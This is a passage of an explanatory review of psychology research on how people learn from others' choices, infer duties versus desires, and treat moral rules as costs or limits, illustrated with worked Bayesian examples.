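Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman (2025), in *No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, turned the slot machines into a fishing game. Its advantage is that some single choices separate the two strategies without a model. Suppose there are three boats:

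- boat A catches trout 80 per cent of the time and perch 20 per cent;
- boat B catches perch 80 per cent of the time and carp 20 per cent;
- boat C catches carp 80 per cent of the time and trout 20 per cent.

One kind of fish is valuable. A mentor knows which kind and always takes the better of the two available boats. On the first and third days the mentor takes C over B, and on the second day A over B. On the fourth day the participant chooses between A and C. An imitator will take C, which the mentor chose on two of the three days, including the most recent.

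An emulator reasons about each day in turn. The first choice rules out perch, since B would have been better for perch. The second also rules out carp, so trout must have been valuable that day. If the valuable fish has a 20 per cent chance of changing each day, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.72 that it is trout on the fourth day. The mentor took boat C twice only because A wasn't there, and on the fourth day A has about a 0.60 chance of catching the valuable fish, compared with 0.29 for C.

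Levy and colleagues analysed 226 people, who each faced eight choices of this kind. On average, participants took the emulator's boat 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, so they preferred emulation but were far from consistent. A model that mixed emulation with copying the mentor's latest choice best fitted participants' choices across the whole game. Levy and colleagues suggest that people may fall back on copying when they lose concentration or can't make sense of what the mentor did.

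In that mixture, the imitator remembers only one choice. Anis Najar and colleagues (2020) argue for a longer-lasting form of imitation, in which another person's action works as a pseudo-reward. Seeing someone choose an option makes it more valuable to the observer, which can influence later choices. The man might come to like the farther café because he has often seen his colleague go there, without wondering what she likes about it. If so, a lasting preference for something other people choose isn't enough to show that the observer has inferred their rewards. Remembering old choices was less useful in the fishing game, because the valuable fish changed every six or seven days.

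### People who use neither strategy

Studies with 30 people per group can't show much about how individuals differ. Wu, Oh and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in autism-like traits are associated with reduced goal emulation*, put the slot-machine task online and analysed samples of 943 and 352 people. This time the models included a fixed mixture of strategies. *Emulation and Imitation during Observational Learning* (2025), a summary by the first author, Qianying Wu, describes four groups: people who mainly imitated, mainly emulated, mixed the two, or did not appear to learn from the actor.

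People who reported more autism-like traits, such as difficulty in social situations, tended to emulate less, but they did not imitate detectably less. The correlation with emulation was weak (−0.124 in the larger sample, or about 1.5 per cent of the variation between people). It appeared again in the second sample, and differences in social anxiety did not explain it.

People who emulate less do not necessarily copy more. In an interview for Dolan's *Autistic traits linked to specific pattern of social learning, study finds* (2024), Wu said that some participants followed fixed patterns, such as always choosing red, and that this was also associated with autism-like traits. She added that the researchers had not confirmed any diagnoses, so the results may not apply to autistic people. By contrast, Dolan's *Unpredictable preferences, not flawed learning, drive social misunderstandings in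 autism* (2026) describes a newer study in which autistic and non-autistic people used very similar strategies to learn what others prefer.

Outside these tasks, people can usually also learn from their own experience. In *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* (Charpentier, Wu and colleagues, 2024), 619 people in two online studies saw their own rewards as well as an actor's choices. When the two sources pointed to different options, participants on average followed each about half the time. Some shifted between the sources as the sources' reliability changed, some kept to a fixed mixture, some used only one, and some seemed to learn from neither. So even if most people can infer rewards, the choice claim may hold for some people and not others in the same situation.

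### Inferring whom to copy

People can also combine copying with inferring rewards. The new employee might notice that one colleague shares his taste in coffee and then copy her lunch orders without thinking about the food. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, tested this idea with 150 people who collected coloured gems in a grid world. Each participant knew what three of the gems were worth to them and watched two simulated actors, only one of whom valued the gems the same way.

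In the next stage, 72 of the participants could see which way each actor went but not where the gems were. Sixty-three of them, or 87.5 per cent, took a path closer to that of the actor who shared their values. They then faced new gems of unknown worth, and 69 per cent followed the same actor on the first of two levels and 76 per cent on the second. A diner who knows none of the dishes on a menu might similarly order what a friend orders, guessing that he will like it because they have liked the same food in the past.

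The other 78 participants had to make a longer inference. They saw two new actors, one of whom made the same choices as the original actor who had shared their values. The original actors then left, and participants chose between new gems with only the new actors to guide them. On the first level, about two thirds followed the new actor whose choices had matched those of the original actor who shared their values. On the second, only 53 per cent did, no better than chance, perhaps because some were curious about the gem they hadn't tried.

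Taylor-Davies and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that people infer reward functions and copy people whose rewards resemble their own. A simpler explanation is that participants noticed who had made the choices they themselves would have made, without estimating how much anyone valued anything. Participants may also have thought that one actor was better at the game, although the instructions said that the actors were equally capable. When explaining their decisions, 53 of the 150 participants mentioned choosing at random, so many may not have understood the task.

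### The price of a deeper inference

An observer can copy the actor's policy, infer what the actor values, or also infer what the actor believes about the world. Charley Wu, Natalia Vélez and Fiery Cushman (2022) explain when people should use each strategy. Witt, Vasama and colleagues (2023), in *Playing to win or playing to learn?*, summarise their account as a trade-off between how much computation a strategy takes and how flexibly the observer can use the result.

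In the café example, the man could learn his colleague's routine, or he could work out that she values strong coffee. If he also worked out that she believes the corner café serves only instant, he could check whether she is right and perhaps save himself the walk. Each step takes more thought, so on this account he should take it only when the simpler strategy no longer works well enough.

Witt and colleagues designed a card game to distinguish all three strategies. Before each choice, 71 participants saw an all-knowing demonstrator pick the best of three cards. They then chose from their own set of three, which always included the card the demonstrator had picked and sometimes included a better one. They knew that the cards' ranking would reverse once in each round, but not when.

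Suppose the cards are ranked from A, the best, to F, the worst, and the demonstrator suddenly picks F over B. Someone who has learned a separate value for each card will think better of F and worse of B, but will still rate A highly. Someone who realises that the ranking has reversed will know at once that A is now the worst card.

Participants picked the best card 57 per cent of the time, slightly less often than if they had always copied the demonstrator. They copied more when copying was the best choice. When it was not, they recovered from the reversal faster than a simulated learner that inferred only values, and about as fast as one that also inferred whether a reversal had happened. Witt and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because they compared average performance with simulations and did not fit the models to individual choices. The demonstrator was also never wrong, so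 participants could succeed by thinking about the cards without considering what the demonstrator believed.

The number of cards gave a partial test of the trade-off, since a longer ranking is harder to keep in mind. With more cards, participants did not copy more overall, but they did copy more when copying was a mistake, as one would expect if they fell back on the strategy that takes less mental effort.

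Levy and colleagues tested the trade-off more directly by raising the stakes. In half of the fishing game, the valuable fish was worth ten times as much, which gave participants more reason to make the effort to emulate. The higher stakes made no detectable difference to how much they emulated. In the best-fitting model that let the mixture depend on the stakes, the average weight on emulation was 0.64 when the stakes were low and 0.63 when they were high.

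One explanation is that emulation took little effort in this game, since participants knew what each boat caught and had to infer only which of three fish was valuable. Copying may also take more effort than the account assumes. Levy and colleagues point out that other primates mostly emulate, while humans are unusual in copying actions precisely. They suggest repeating the experiment with more complex rewards, or with boats whose catches are harder to predict, so that people might decide emulation isn't worth the effort when little is at stake.

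## Whether observers can tell a duty from a desire

In nearly all the experiments so far, the actor was free to choose, so an observer could treat each choice as evidence of what the actor liked. People at work have less freedom. When a nurse stays an hour after her shift to sit with a frightened patient, she may enjoy the patient's company, she may have to wait until a colleague arrives, or both. A trainee watching her would see the same behaviour in each case.

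If he thinks she had to stay, he will expect to have to do the same one evening, but he won't expect her to visit on her day off.

### How a duty explains away a desire

The trainee can learn more about the nurse's wishes by finding out whether she had a duty to stay. When either of two causes could have produced an event, learning that one was present usually makes the other less likely. Statisticians call this explaining away.

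The forward model of the inverse planning view shows how much difference it can make. Suppose staying costs the nurse 2 in tiredness and leaving on time is worth 0. If she likes sitting with the patient, staying brings a reward of 3, and if she has a duty to stay, that adds another 3. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, she stays with probability

- 0.12 if she has neither reason;
- 0.73 if she has just one of them;
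- 0.98 if she has both.

The trainee starts by giving each reason a probability of 0.5, independently of the other. When he sees her stay, the probability that she likes the task rises to 0.67. If he then learns that the rota required her to stay, it falls to 0.57, and if he learns that she was free to go, it rises to 0.86. Even when the rota required her to stay, the probability remains above 0.5 because people sometimes neglect their duties, and are more likely to do so when they dislike the task.

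If she had left on time, a duty to stay would have strengthened the evidence that she doesn't like sitting with the patient. The probability that she likes it would have dropped to 0.06 with the duty and to 0.23 without it.

### Counting a freelancer's choices

Baker, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *People use mixed strategies to make efficient but structured inferences about agents in roles*, tested whether people make inferences of this kind. (This is Aaron Baker, not the Chris Baker who led the maze and food-truck studies.) Participants read about a freelance worker called Teal, who each hour chooses one of two available tasks. Of the four tasks in total, two belong to the job and earn a fixed payment, and the other two earn nothing. After seeing four choices, participants rated how much Teal cared about the job and how much Teal liked each task.

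In the researchers' main model, Teal's reward for a task t is

R(t) = personal reward for t + role reward, if t belongs to the job

R(t) = personal reward for t, if it doesn't

Personal rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the role reward lies between 0 and 1. The model initially treats all values in these ranges as equally likely. It then uses Bayes' rule to estimate all the rewards together, assuming that Teal chooses by the softmax rule.

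Baker and colleagues compared this model with two ways of counting. The simpler one scores each task by how often Teal chose it, and the job by how often Teal chose any paid task. The other divides each count by the number of times Teal could have made that choice.

In one trial, Teal chooses a paid task with test tubes whenever it is available, but chooses unpaid painting over a paid task with a microscope. Teal may like test tubes best and painting second best, or may care about the job but hate the microscope. The numbers below, which fall within the model's ranges, show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Each sum is the personal reward plus the role reward.

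| Task | Teal likes test tubes | Teal cares about the job |
|---|---|---|
| Test tubes (paid) | 0.9 + 0 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 = 0.9 |
| Microscope (paid) | −0.1 + 0 = −0.1 | −1 + 0.9 = −0.1 |
| Painting (unpaid) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The totals are the same, so both explanations predict the same choices, however long we watch Teal at work. The model assigns both equal probability and gives some of the credit to each. To separate them, we would need to see Teal on a day off. Without the role reward, the first Teal would still prefer test tubes to painting (0.9 against 0.4), but the second would rather paint (0.4 against 0). Baker and colleagues plan to ask people what they expect someone to do after leaving a role.

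Counting gives definite scores immediately. Suppose Teal makes four choices, picking test tubes over painting, over the microscope and over the other unpaid task, and painting over the microscope. The simple count is 3 for test tubes, 1 for painting, 0 for the other two tasks and 3 for the job. Dividing each count by the number of times the option was available gives 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.75. Both methods score the microscope and the other unpaid task equally. The main model would rate the microscope lower, because Teal gave up money to avoid it but passed over the other task only once, for Teal's favourite task.

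Fifty American adults took part in the first experiment and 50 others in the second. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with the average ratings.

| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal and role rewards | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Times chosen, divided by opportunities | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Times chosen | 0.92 | 0.95 |

In the first experiment, all three models fitted well, and neither counting method did detectably better than the main model because the models mostly made similar predictions. For the second experiment, Baker and colleagues therefore picked 20 trials in which the main model's predictions were almost unrelated to those of either counting method. On these trials the simple count predicted people's ratings almost perfectly, while the main model's correlation with them was low enough to be due to chance.

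This fits poorly with the inverse planning view that observers should consider what a person gives up. The simple count leaves out what Teal turned down and how often each task was available.

People did more than count. The count produces only a few scores, so many of the ratings share the same one. Baker and colleagues checked whether the main model could predict how people's ratings differed among those with the same score. In the second experiment, the model predicted these differences well in two of the four large groups, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.75. In those two groups, the ratings divided neatly into paid and unpaid tasks. When Teal had chosen a paid and an unpaid task equally often, people tended to think that Teal liked the paid one less, as they should if the job partly explains the choice.

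People may start with a count and then adjust it by something like Bayesian inference, or they may count in a more sophisticated way that the researchers have not yet described. The simple count correlated with the main model at 0.74 across all 1,365 possible trials, so someone who counts will often reach nearly the same answer with much less work.

Teal's situation is also only loosely like the nurse's. A freelancer who paints all day breaks no rule and lets nobody down, and the instructions described the job as doing tasks that pay. The model's "role reward" could just be a liking for money. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people perform roles for many reasons, including money and status, and that their question about how much Teal "cares" doesn't distinguish between these reasons. The experiments therefore show that people can separate a task's own appeal from an outside reason for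 doing it, but that reason need not be an obligation.

### What sharing a hot dog reveals

A social expectation can also discourage an action, and someone who acts anyway then seems to have wanted something badly. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, built this into an inverse planning model. They divide the cost of an action into physical effort and social discomfort:

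cost = effort + discomfort

discomfort = risk × (1 − I)^γ

Here, I is the intimacy of two people's relationship, from 0 for the most formal to 1 for the closest. The risk of an action is how far it exposes the two to each other, for example through touch, saliva or secrets. The exponent γ sets how quickly closeness reduces the discomfort. At I = 0.5, the discomfort falls to a half if γ = 1 and to a quarter if γ = 2.

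The model treats a relationship as part of the surroundings, like a wall in a maze. Just as a wall makes a route longer for anyone who walks it, a formal relationship makes sharing a fork more uncomfortable for any two people. The model assumes everyone knows this, but an observer has to work out how close these two people are. To keep this manageable, the model treats the pair as a single planner, so it can't represent a case where one of them shares reluctantly.

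In one story participants read, Carissa and Josh are at a basketball game with only enough cash for one hot dog. They can go without, cut it in half with a plastic knife, or take turns biting it. Suppose the hot dog is worth 3 to them, fetching a knife from the next counter subtracts 1, and the discomfort of taking turns subtracts 4 × (1 − I), where I is their intimacy. The discomfort is 0.4 for a couple with an intimacy of 0.9 and 3.2 for two colleagues with an intimacy of 0.2. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, the couple will take turns with probability 0.62 and the colleagues with probability 0.09. An observer who sees them take turns therefore has evidence of about 7 to 1 that they are a couple rather than colleagues.

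If the nearest knife is on the far side of the arena and fetching it costs 4, the probabilities become 0.91 and 0.37. The evidence then falls to about 2.4 to 1, because the lack of a nearby knife explains some of the apparent closeness.

Chen and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments with 1,554 people in the United States. Each participant read 16 stories about pairs of people and gave ratings before and after learning what the pair did. In three experiments, participants knew the pair's relationship and judged how much the pair wanted something. In the other three, they knew how much the pair wanted it and judged the relationship. In four of the six, they also judged the physical situation, such as how far away a knife was. The first four experiments were about food, and the last two covered other kinds of exposure, such as sharing a sleeping bag, lending someone an unlocked phone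 or confiding the details of a breakup.

The ratings changed as the model predicts. Participants inferred a stronger desire for the food when a formal pair shared it than when a close pair did. When a close pair declined to share, participants took this as a stronger sign that the pair didn't want the food than when a formal pair declined. When two people ate from the same hot dog, participants inferred that they were close, but less strongly if both were very hungry or a knife was hard to get.

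The model's predictions correlated with the average changes in ratings at 0.991 for desire and 0.987 for relationships in the food stories, and at 0.988 in the other stories. Because participants disagreed with one another, even a perfect model would be expected to reach only about 0.997. Chen and colleagues also tested two reduced models. One leaves out discomfort, so it predicts nearly the same desire whether the pair are strangers or spouses. The other includes only discomfort, so it treats sharing as a sign of closeness regardless of how hungry the pair are.

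As in the maze studies, the high correlations describe averages. Chen and colleagues also report how well each model predicts individual answers to stories it was not fitted to. The table converts these results into ratios, where 10 means that the full model made a typical participant's set of answers 10 times as probable as the reduced model did.

| Stories | What participants judged | Compared with no discomfort | Compared with only discomfort |
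|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Desire | 1.1 | 27 |
| Food | Desire and physical situation | 1.4 | 310 |
| Food | Relationship | 88 | 1.1 |
| Food | Relationship and physical situation | 13 | 22 |
| Other | Desire and physical situation | 1.2 | 74 |
| Other | Relationship and physical situation | 9 | 6 |

Many of the large ratios are unsurprising, because a model that leaves out desire or relationships can't predict judgements of whichever it omits. The ratios of 1.1 are more informative. When participants judged only desire, a model that ignored the relationship predicted their answers almost as well as the full model. When they judged only the relationship, the rule that sharing means closeness also did almost as well. Both differences are detectable, so people seem to let one cause explain away another, but the effect is small compared with how much individual answers vary.

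The small advantages also depend partly on a change that Chen and colleagues made after seeing where the model went wrong. When the pair's action was surprising, the revised model gave more weight to the alternatives most relevant to the question. Without this change, and with the other settings as preregistered, the full model had no detectable advantage over the model without discomfort in the two experiments where people judged desire and the physical situation together. Chen and colleagues disclose all this, and also that they had planned to make the prediction of individual answers their main measure but switched to the correlations.

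The study addresses one weakness of earlier work, in which researchers supplied the actor's options. A language model instead read each story, proposed what else the pair could have done (typically two to four alternatives), and rated the effort and risk of each action. The full and reduced models used the same lists, so comparing them tests how people might weigh the alternatives, not whether people would think of them. The ratings also reflect American habits. In some places, new acquaintances kiss on the cheek or discuss their salaries without embarrassment.

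Discomfort also differs from duty. Two colleagues who share a hot dog may feel awkward without having done anything wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that interactions governed by institutional roles, such as those between doctor and patient, may require a separate way of thinking, which Jara-Ettinger and Dunham call the institutional stance.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

An inverse planning model correlates with people's judgements at 0.99 in one study and 0.16 in the other, but the two studies gave people very different things to judge. Teal made four choices, presented without any background, which people could easily count. Carissa and Josh did only one thing, so counting would not help anyone decide whether they were a couple, but the story gave many details about why they might have done it.

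The two teams also compared their models with different alternatives. Baker and colleagues looked for trials on which counting and Bayesian inference give different answers, while Chen and colleagues compared their model only with reduced versions of itself. Chen and colleagues did not test a simple rule that starts from "sharing means closeness" and then lowers the rating if the pair are hungry, and again if the knife is far away. Such a rule could produce much the same averages without any model of how people choose. Their model was also more flexible, because they fitted several parameters to 15 of the stories before predicting the sixteenth, whereas Baker and colleagues used a pilot study to fix their single rationality parameter in advance.

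The result of 0.16 is good evidence that people rely on counting when they see a series of simple choices. The result of 0.99 is good evidence that people consider other causes when a story mentions them, but weaker evidence about how they do it. In both studies, people inferred less desire when something else helped explain the action.

An experiment could combine the two by giving people both duties to consider and something to count. Suppose one nurse stays late on three evenings when the rota requires it and goes home on the fourth, when she is free to leave. A second nurse appears on only one evening, when she is free to leave, and stays. Someone who only counted the evenings each nurse stayed would conclude that the first likes staying more, because she stayed three times and the second stayed once. With the numbers used earlier, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.43 that the first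 nurse likes staying and 0.86 that the second does.

### What people expect from a job title

Observers often know what someone's job is before she does anything, so they don't have to infer her duties from her behaviour. Baker, Dunham and Jara-Ettinger (2024), in *Roles guide rapid inferences about agent knowledge and behavior*, measured how quickly people use such knowledge. Three hundred people read short stories a few words at a time, pressing a key to reveal each new part. In one story, the reader is at a car repair shop with a mechanic and another customer, and puts car keys and a phone on the counter. People read the end of the story fastest when the mechanic took the keys. They were about 0.4 seconds slower when the mechanic took the phone, and slightly slower still when the other customer took the keys.

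The researchers published a longer version in *Communications Psychology* in August 2026. According to Silicon Canals, a news site, it includes a new study of what happens when one person replaces another. In one story, a postal worker's truck blocks the reader's car, and ten minutes later the reader complains to a different postal worker. In other versions, the truck belongs to a customer, and the reader complains either to the same customer or to a different one. Across this and two similar stories, people took an average of 1.35 seconds to read the last words when one worker replaced another, 1.33 seconds when the customer stayed the same, and 1.57 seconds when one customer replaced another.

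This fits the idea that duties belong to positions and desires to people. But the researchers did not report a direct test of the small difference between the first two figures. The two versions behind those figures also differ both in whether someone has a role and in whether anyone is replaced.

Roles also affected what people remembered. In the journal version of the first study, 92 per cent of readers correctly recalled who had taken the object when it was the person whose job was to take it, but only 69 per cent did when it was a friend or another customer. Readers chose between two people, so the other 31 per cent had named the worker. They may have assumed that they had misread the story and reconstructed it to make sense.

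The evidence that roles create expectations about knowledge is weaker. In another study, people read more slowly when a fellow patient mentioned the reader's ulcer than when a doctor did. This difference disappeared when the researchers excluded unusually slow responses under their preregistered rule. They argue, reasonably, that the rule removes the delays they were looking for, but they changed it after seeing the data. Readers might also expect doctors to talk about ulcers, without thinking about what doctors know.

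Reading times show that a reader found something unexpected, but not what motive the reader had in mind. A reader who expects the mechanic to take the keys may think she has to, may think she wants to get on with the repair, or may not think about her reasons. Observers can infer from a job title that a person probably has a duty, but they still have to decide how much of the person's behaviour that duty explains.

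### When children separate wanting from having to

Three-year-olds object when a puppet breaks the rules of a game, but they could do so without understanding that a rule can make people act against their own wishes. To study this understanding, psychologists have asked children how someone feels after keeping or breaking a rule. If a boy wants to run after his ball but stays on the pavement because he is not allowed in the road, a child who thinks only about desires will say he is sad, while one who also thinks about the rule may say he is proud.

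UC Davis' *Children Learn to Feel Good About Following Rules* describes a study by the psychologist Kristin Lagattuta. By the age of seven, children more often recognised that a person can feel good after using willpower to resist a desire, and bad after breaking a rule to get what she wanted. Children whose explanations mentioned rules and consequences more often were more likely to give these answers.

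Younger children may be able to reason this way but seldom think of the rule unprompted. In *Young children's knowledge about the influence of thoughts on emotions* (2008), four-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults heard about characters who had decided to keep or break a rule and were then thinking about desires, rules, bad outcomes or punishment. When characters were thinking about their desires, both children and adults seldom predicted that keeping the rule would feel good or that breaking it would feel bad. They made these predictions much more often for the other kinds of thought. The study had only 48 participants across the three age groups, so it could easily have missed differences between them.

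In both studies, children learned from the story what the character wanted and what the rule was. A child watching the nurse would have a harder task, because they would have to work out from her behaviour whether she stayed because she wanted to or because of a rule. Researchers could test whether children can do this by showing them one person who tidies a room after being told to and another who tidies it unasked, then asking which is more likely to tidy up on a free afternoon.

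## Whether ethical constraints are weighed like costs or rule options out

A trainee who concludes that a nurse stayed late because of a duty still doesn't know what, if anything, would make her leave. She might go home for a sick child, or for a concert, or not at all. On the penalty model, doing wrong is a drawback like any other, so a large enough gain outweighs it. On the limit model, no gain makes up for doing wrong, either because the person never considers the wrong act or because she ranks it below every permitted act.

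Suppose two customers are each alone with the tip jar in a café. For the first, leaving the money has a utility of 0 and stealing it carries a penalty of 10. The second treats theft as off limits. If the money is worth 5 to each of them, stealing has a utility of 5 − 10 = −5 for the first customer, so both leave it. If the money is worth 20, stealing has a utility of 10 for the first customer, so he takes it, while the second still leaves it.

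Most people rarely get the chance to steal a lot unseen, so ordinary behaviour may never show which model is right. Under the softmax rule with β = 1, the first customer resists a jar worth 5 with probability 0.993. Seeing someone resist it 100 times therefore favours a limit over a penalty of 10 by only about 2 to 1. Seeing them refuse a jar worth 20 once favours the limit by about 22,000 to 1, but is no evidence against a penalty of 1,000. More refusals only raise the smallest penalty that fits. A single theft, however, suggests that the thief has no such limit.

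### Acts that don't come to mind

Someone who never considers stealing has not weighed it against other options, so her restraint is not evidence of how much she would have to gain before she stole. *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (Phillips, 2017) describes a study by Phillips and Fiery Cushman on which actions people treat as real options. Participants read about people with problems, such as a car that breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged whether various actions were possible. The 144 actions included ordinary ones (taking a taxi), physically impossible ones (levitating), immoral ones (hijacking a car) and irrational ones (selling one's car for a ride).

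Half the participants had 1.5 seconds to answer, and the others could take as long as they liked. Those with unlimited time rarely said that immoral or irrational acts were impossible, but those who had to hurry said so almost 40 per cent of the time. Time pressure made no real difference to answers about ordinary acts.

Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the effect for immoral acts and found that it depends on how bad the act is, for example killing a person or torturing a child. A strict limit would not obviously produce such differences, although people might rule out worse acts more reliably.

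When people quickly judge an immoral act impossible, the judgment may not be specifically moral. They may at first reject immoral, irrational and improbable acts in the same way. In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, participants answered one of five questions about 240 actions, such as whether an action was morally acceptable or whether the person should do it. For immoral acts, average answers to the different questions correlated only weakly when participants took their time (a mean of 0.23) but strongly when they hurried (0.83). Hurried participants were also more likely to call improbable and irrational acts impermissible.

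In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) review research on how people narrow down their options. They conclude that the acts people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. Such a filter could keep the customer from thinking of theft, even without a moral rule, because theft usually turns out badly. But if a friend pointed at the jar, the customer might weigh the theft like any other option. Evidence that people overlook immoral acts therefore does not show that they would refuse to perform them.

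Time pressure does not generally make people apply limits rather than weigh outcomes. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, about 1,100 people judged dilemmas in which causing harm would produce the better overall outcome. They favoured causing the harm 49 per cent of the time under time pressure and 45 per cent after a delay, which was not a statistically detectable difference. *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* also reports no detectable effect of time pressure on judgements of morally repugnant behaviour, but its time limits of 10 and 35 seconds gave people time to reconsider.

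### Values that people refuse to sell

People may also consider an act but refuse to put a price on it. Psychologists call values "sacred" or "protected" when people resist trading them for other things, particularly money. Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca wrote about protected values in 1997, and Philip Tetlock has studied what he calls taboo trade-offs, where merely suggesting a price can cause outrage. Putting a very high price on these values would not by itself explain the outrage.

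Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, used real money to find out which values people would sell. Forty-three adults chose between 62 pairs of opposite statements, such as believing or not believing in God, or being a Coke or a Pepsi drinker. They then learned that they could sell any of their choices by signing a document that stated the opposite. For each choice, they could name a price from $1 to $100 or refuse to sell. They rolled dice for a number up to 100, and if it was higher than their price, they sold the choice for that many dollars. Asking for more than they wanted would only risk losing a sale they would have welcomed.

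On average, participants put 59 per cent of their choices up for sale, though individuals ranged from 8 to 100 per cent. They mostly either asked for $1 or refused to sell. In a survey 6 to 14 months later, participants said they had decided based on right and wrong for 73 per cent of the choices they had refused to sell, compared with 28 per cent of the others.

Thirty-two of the participants had read the statements in a brain scanner before they knew about the auction. Statements they later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, which earlier studies had linked to judging right and wrong, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies had linked to retrieving rules from memory. Statements they later offered for sale produced more activity in parietal regions that Berns and colleagues associate with costs and benefits. Berns and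 colleagues conclude that people retrieve sacred values as rules and don't calculate their utility.

The behaviour is weak evidence for limits because the prices were so low. Participants received the average over all 62 choices, so even a roll of 100 added only about $1.60 to their pay. Berns and colleagues argue that a higher maximum would have made little difference, since few people asked for amounts near $100. But someone who wanted $10,000 would also have refused to sell. The scans are also inconclusive because these regions have more than one function. In the slot-machine task with broken machines, for example, activity in the left temporoparietal junction tracked how reliably people could infer the actor's goal.

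People also seem to answer questions about sacred values faster. In *Neuroimaging ‘will to fight’ for sacred values*, supporters of a group associated with Al Qaeda rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. They took 4.7 seconds for sacred values and 5.5 seconds for others, and brain regions involved in deliberation were less active for the sacred ones. We would expect this if they were looking up a rule, but a very large penalty would also lead to quick decisions, just as people in the block-building study answered faster when one option was clearly better.

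### Trading lives for lives

Many people weigh moral considerations against each other when a problem offers intermediate options. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) asked 1,745 people how a country should end a war it is certain to win. The country can keep fighting conventionally, which kills soldiers on both sides, or bomb civilians so that the enemy surrenders sooner. Each civilian death saves more than one soldier.

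The usual moral dilemmas allow only two answers, such as pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others or leaving him alone. Here, most versions also let participants sacrifice some of the civilians to save some of the soldiers, and 71 per cent chose such a compromise at least once. This is evidence against Cushman and Joshua Greene's proposal that people treat the prohibition on harming bystanders as an absolute demand, which they can't weigh against other values.

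Participants might have compromised because they were confused, so Guzmán and colleagues tested whether each person's answers to 21 versions of the problem fitted a single ranking. Consider someone who gives these two answers:

- In one version, she spares no civilians and saves 6 million soldiers, although she could have spared 2 million civilians and saved 2 million soldiers.
- In another, she spares 2 million civilians and saves no soldiers, although she could have spared no civilians and saved 7 million soldiers.

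Her first answer implies that saving 6 million soldiers is better than sparing 2 million civilians and saving 2 million soldiers. Her second implies that sparing 2 million civilians is better than saving 7 million soldiers. No ranking in which saving more lives is better can produce both answers.

Someone answering at random would typically produce 61 such contradictions. When neither the civilians nor the soldiers had chosen the war, 59 per cent of the people who compromised produced none, and 92 per cent produced seven or fewer.

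Greene replied that his theory allows for compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered in *Reply to Greene* that it can't explain why the compromises are so consistent. Consistency doesn't require much weighing, though. Someone who always chose the midpoint between the two extremes would be consistent, because these choices maximise the product of civilians spared and soldiers saved. But she would save half the soldiers in every version, whereas participants on average saved a larger share when each civilian death saved more soldiers. Simple compromise may therefore explain some people's answers, but not the overall pattern.

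The study's results are compatible with some people treating ethical constraints as limits that rule options out. Of the participants, 367 gave the same extreme answer every time. Guzmán and colleagues point out that someone who always spares every civilian could be maximising a function that gives soldiers' lives no weight. Taken literally, that function implies she wouldn't care whether soldiers lived even if no civilians were in danger. But someone who put civilians first and then saved as many soldiers as possible would give the same answers, because participants never had to choose between options that spared equal numbers of civilians.

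Every option in the war also kills many people. People who think all the options are wrong may look for the least bad one, and still refuse to do wrong when a permitted option is available. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making* adds that real situations lack such explicit exchange rates, so it is uncertain how far people make these trade-offs in everyday life.

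### When refusals give way

Whether people will compromise a value for money may depend on what they are asked to do. In the auction, for every pair of statements, more people put their answer up for sale than had earlier said they would take money to change the corresponding behaviour. This may be because signing a document is a smaller step than changing one's life.

In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) varied both the damage an action would do and the incentive for doing it. In their first study, a rich stranger asks a man called Hank to do something to his neighbour's property, from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Doing so would earn Hank between $100 and $1 million or, in one version, save his son from being killed. Each of the 360 participants read about one of these incentives and judged ten kinds of damage.

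About 60 per cent rejected every case they saw, as though Hank's neighbour's property were off limits. The others were more accepting when the damage was small and the payment large. When the son's life was at stake, the vast majority accepted the damage. Different participants judged the payment cases and the threat cases, but the proportions suggest that many who rejected every payment would have made an exception for the son.

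This could mean that the penalty for damaging property is worth more than $1 million and less than a life. Alternatively, people may rank lives above property and property above money, with no exchange rate between them. Or their rule may always have included an exception for emergencies. *Imaginative Thought* describes an experiment in which people had to imagine circumstances that would make an apparently immoral act acceptable. They found various justifications and rarely replied that the act was never acceptable. But they were asked to look for exceptions, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have made any unprompted.

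### What the neighbour would say

Levine and colleagues propose that people sometimes decide whether to break a rule by imagining a negotiation between everyone affected. They call this "virtual bargaining". It is a form of contractualism, the family of moral theories that base right and wrong on what people would agree to.

Suppose the neighbour would let someone paint his house for $1,000. If the stranger offers Hank $100, Hank can't compensate the neighbour, so the two wouldn't agree. If the stranger offers $10,000, both Hank and the neighbour can gain. A $1,000 penalty for painting the house would also rule out the $100 offer and allow the $10,000 one. But if only the total gain mattered, it would make no difference whether Hank shared the money with his neighbour, kept it or gave it away.

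The second study tested this with 163 people. Hank can earn $1 million by painting the house of a stranger called Steve. He has also read about Carol, whose house someone else repainted by mistake. Participants chose the most morally acceptable thing for Hank to do. Forty-two per cent said he should take the money and give some to Steve alone, and another 42 per cent said he should refuse the offer. Fewer than 2 per cent wanted Hank to give the money to charity, which would probably do more good, and nobody wanted him to pay only Carol.

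In a further study with 582 people, Hank's neighbour was either reasonable and would probably agree to the painting, or unreasonable and would probably refuse even if it left him better off. Participants were more likely to recommend painting the house and sharing the money when the neighbour was reasonable. A smaller study had given inconclusive results.

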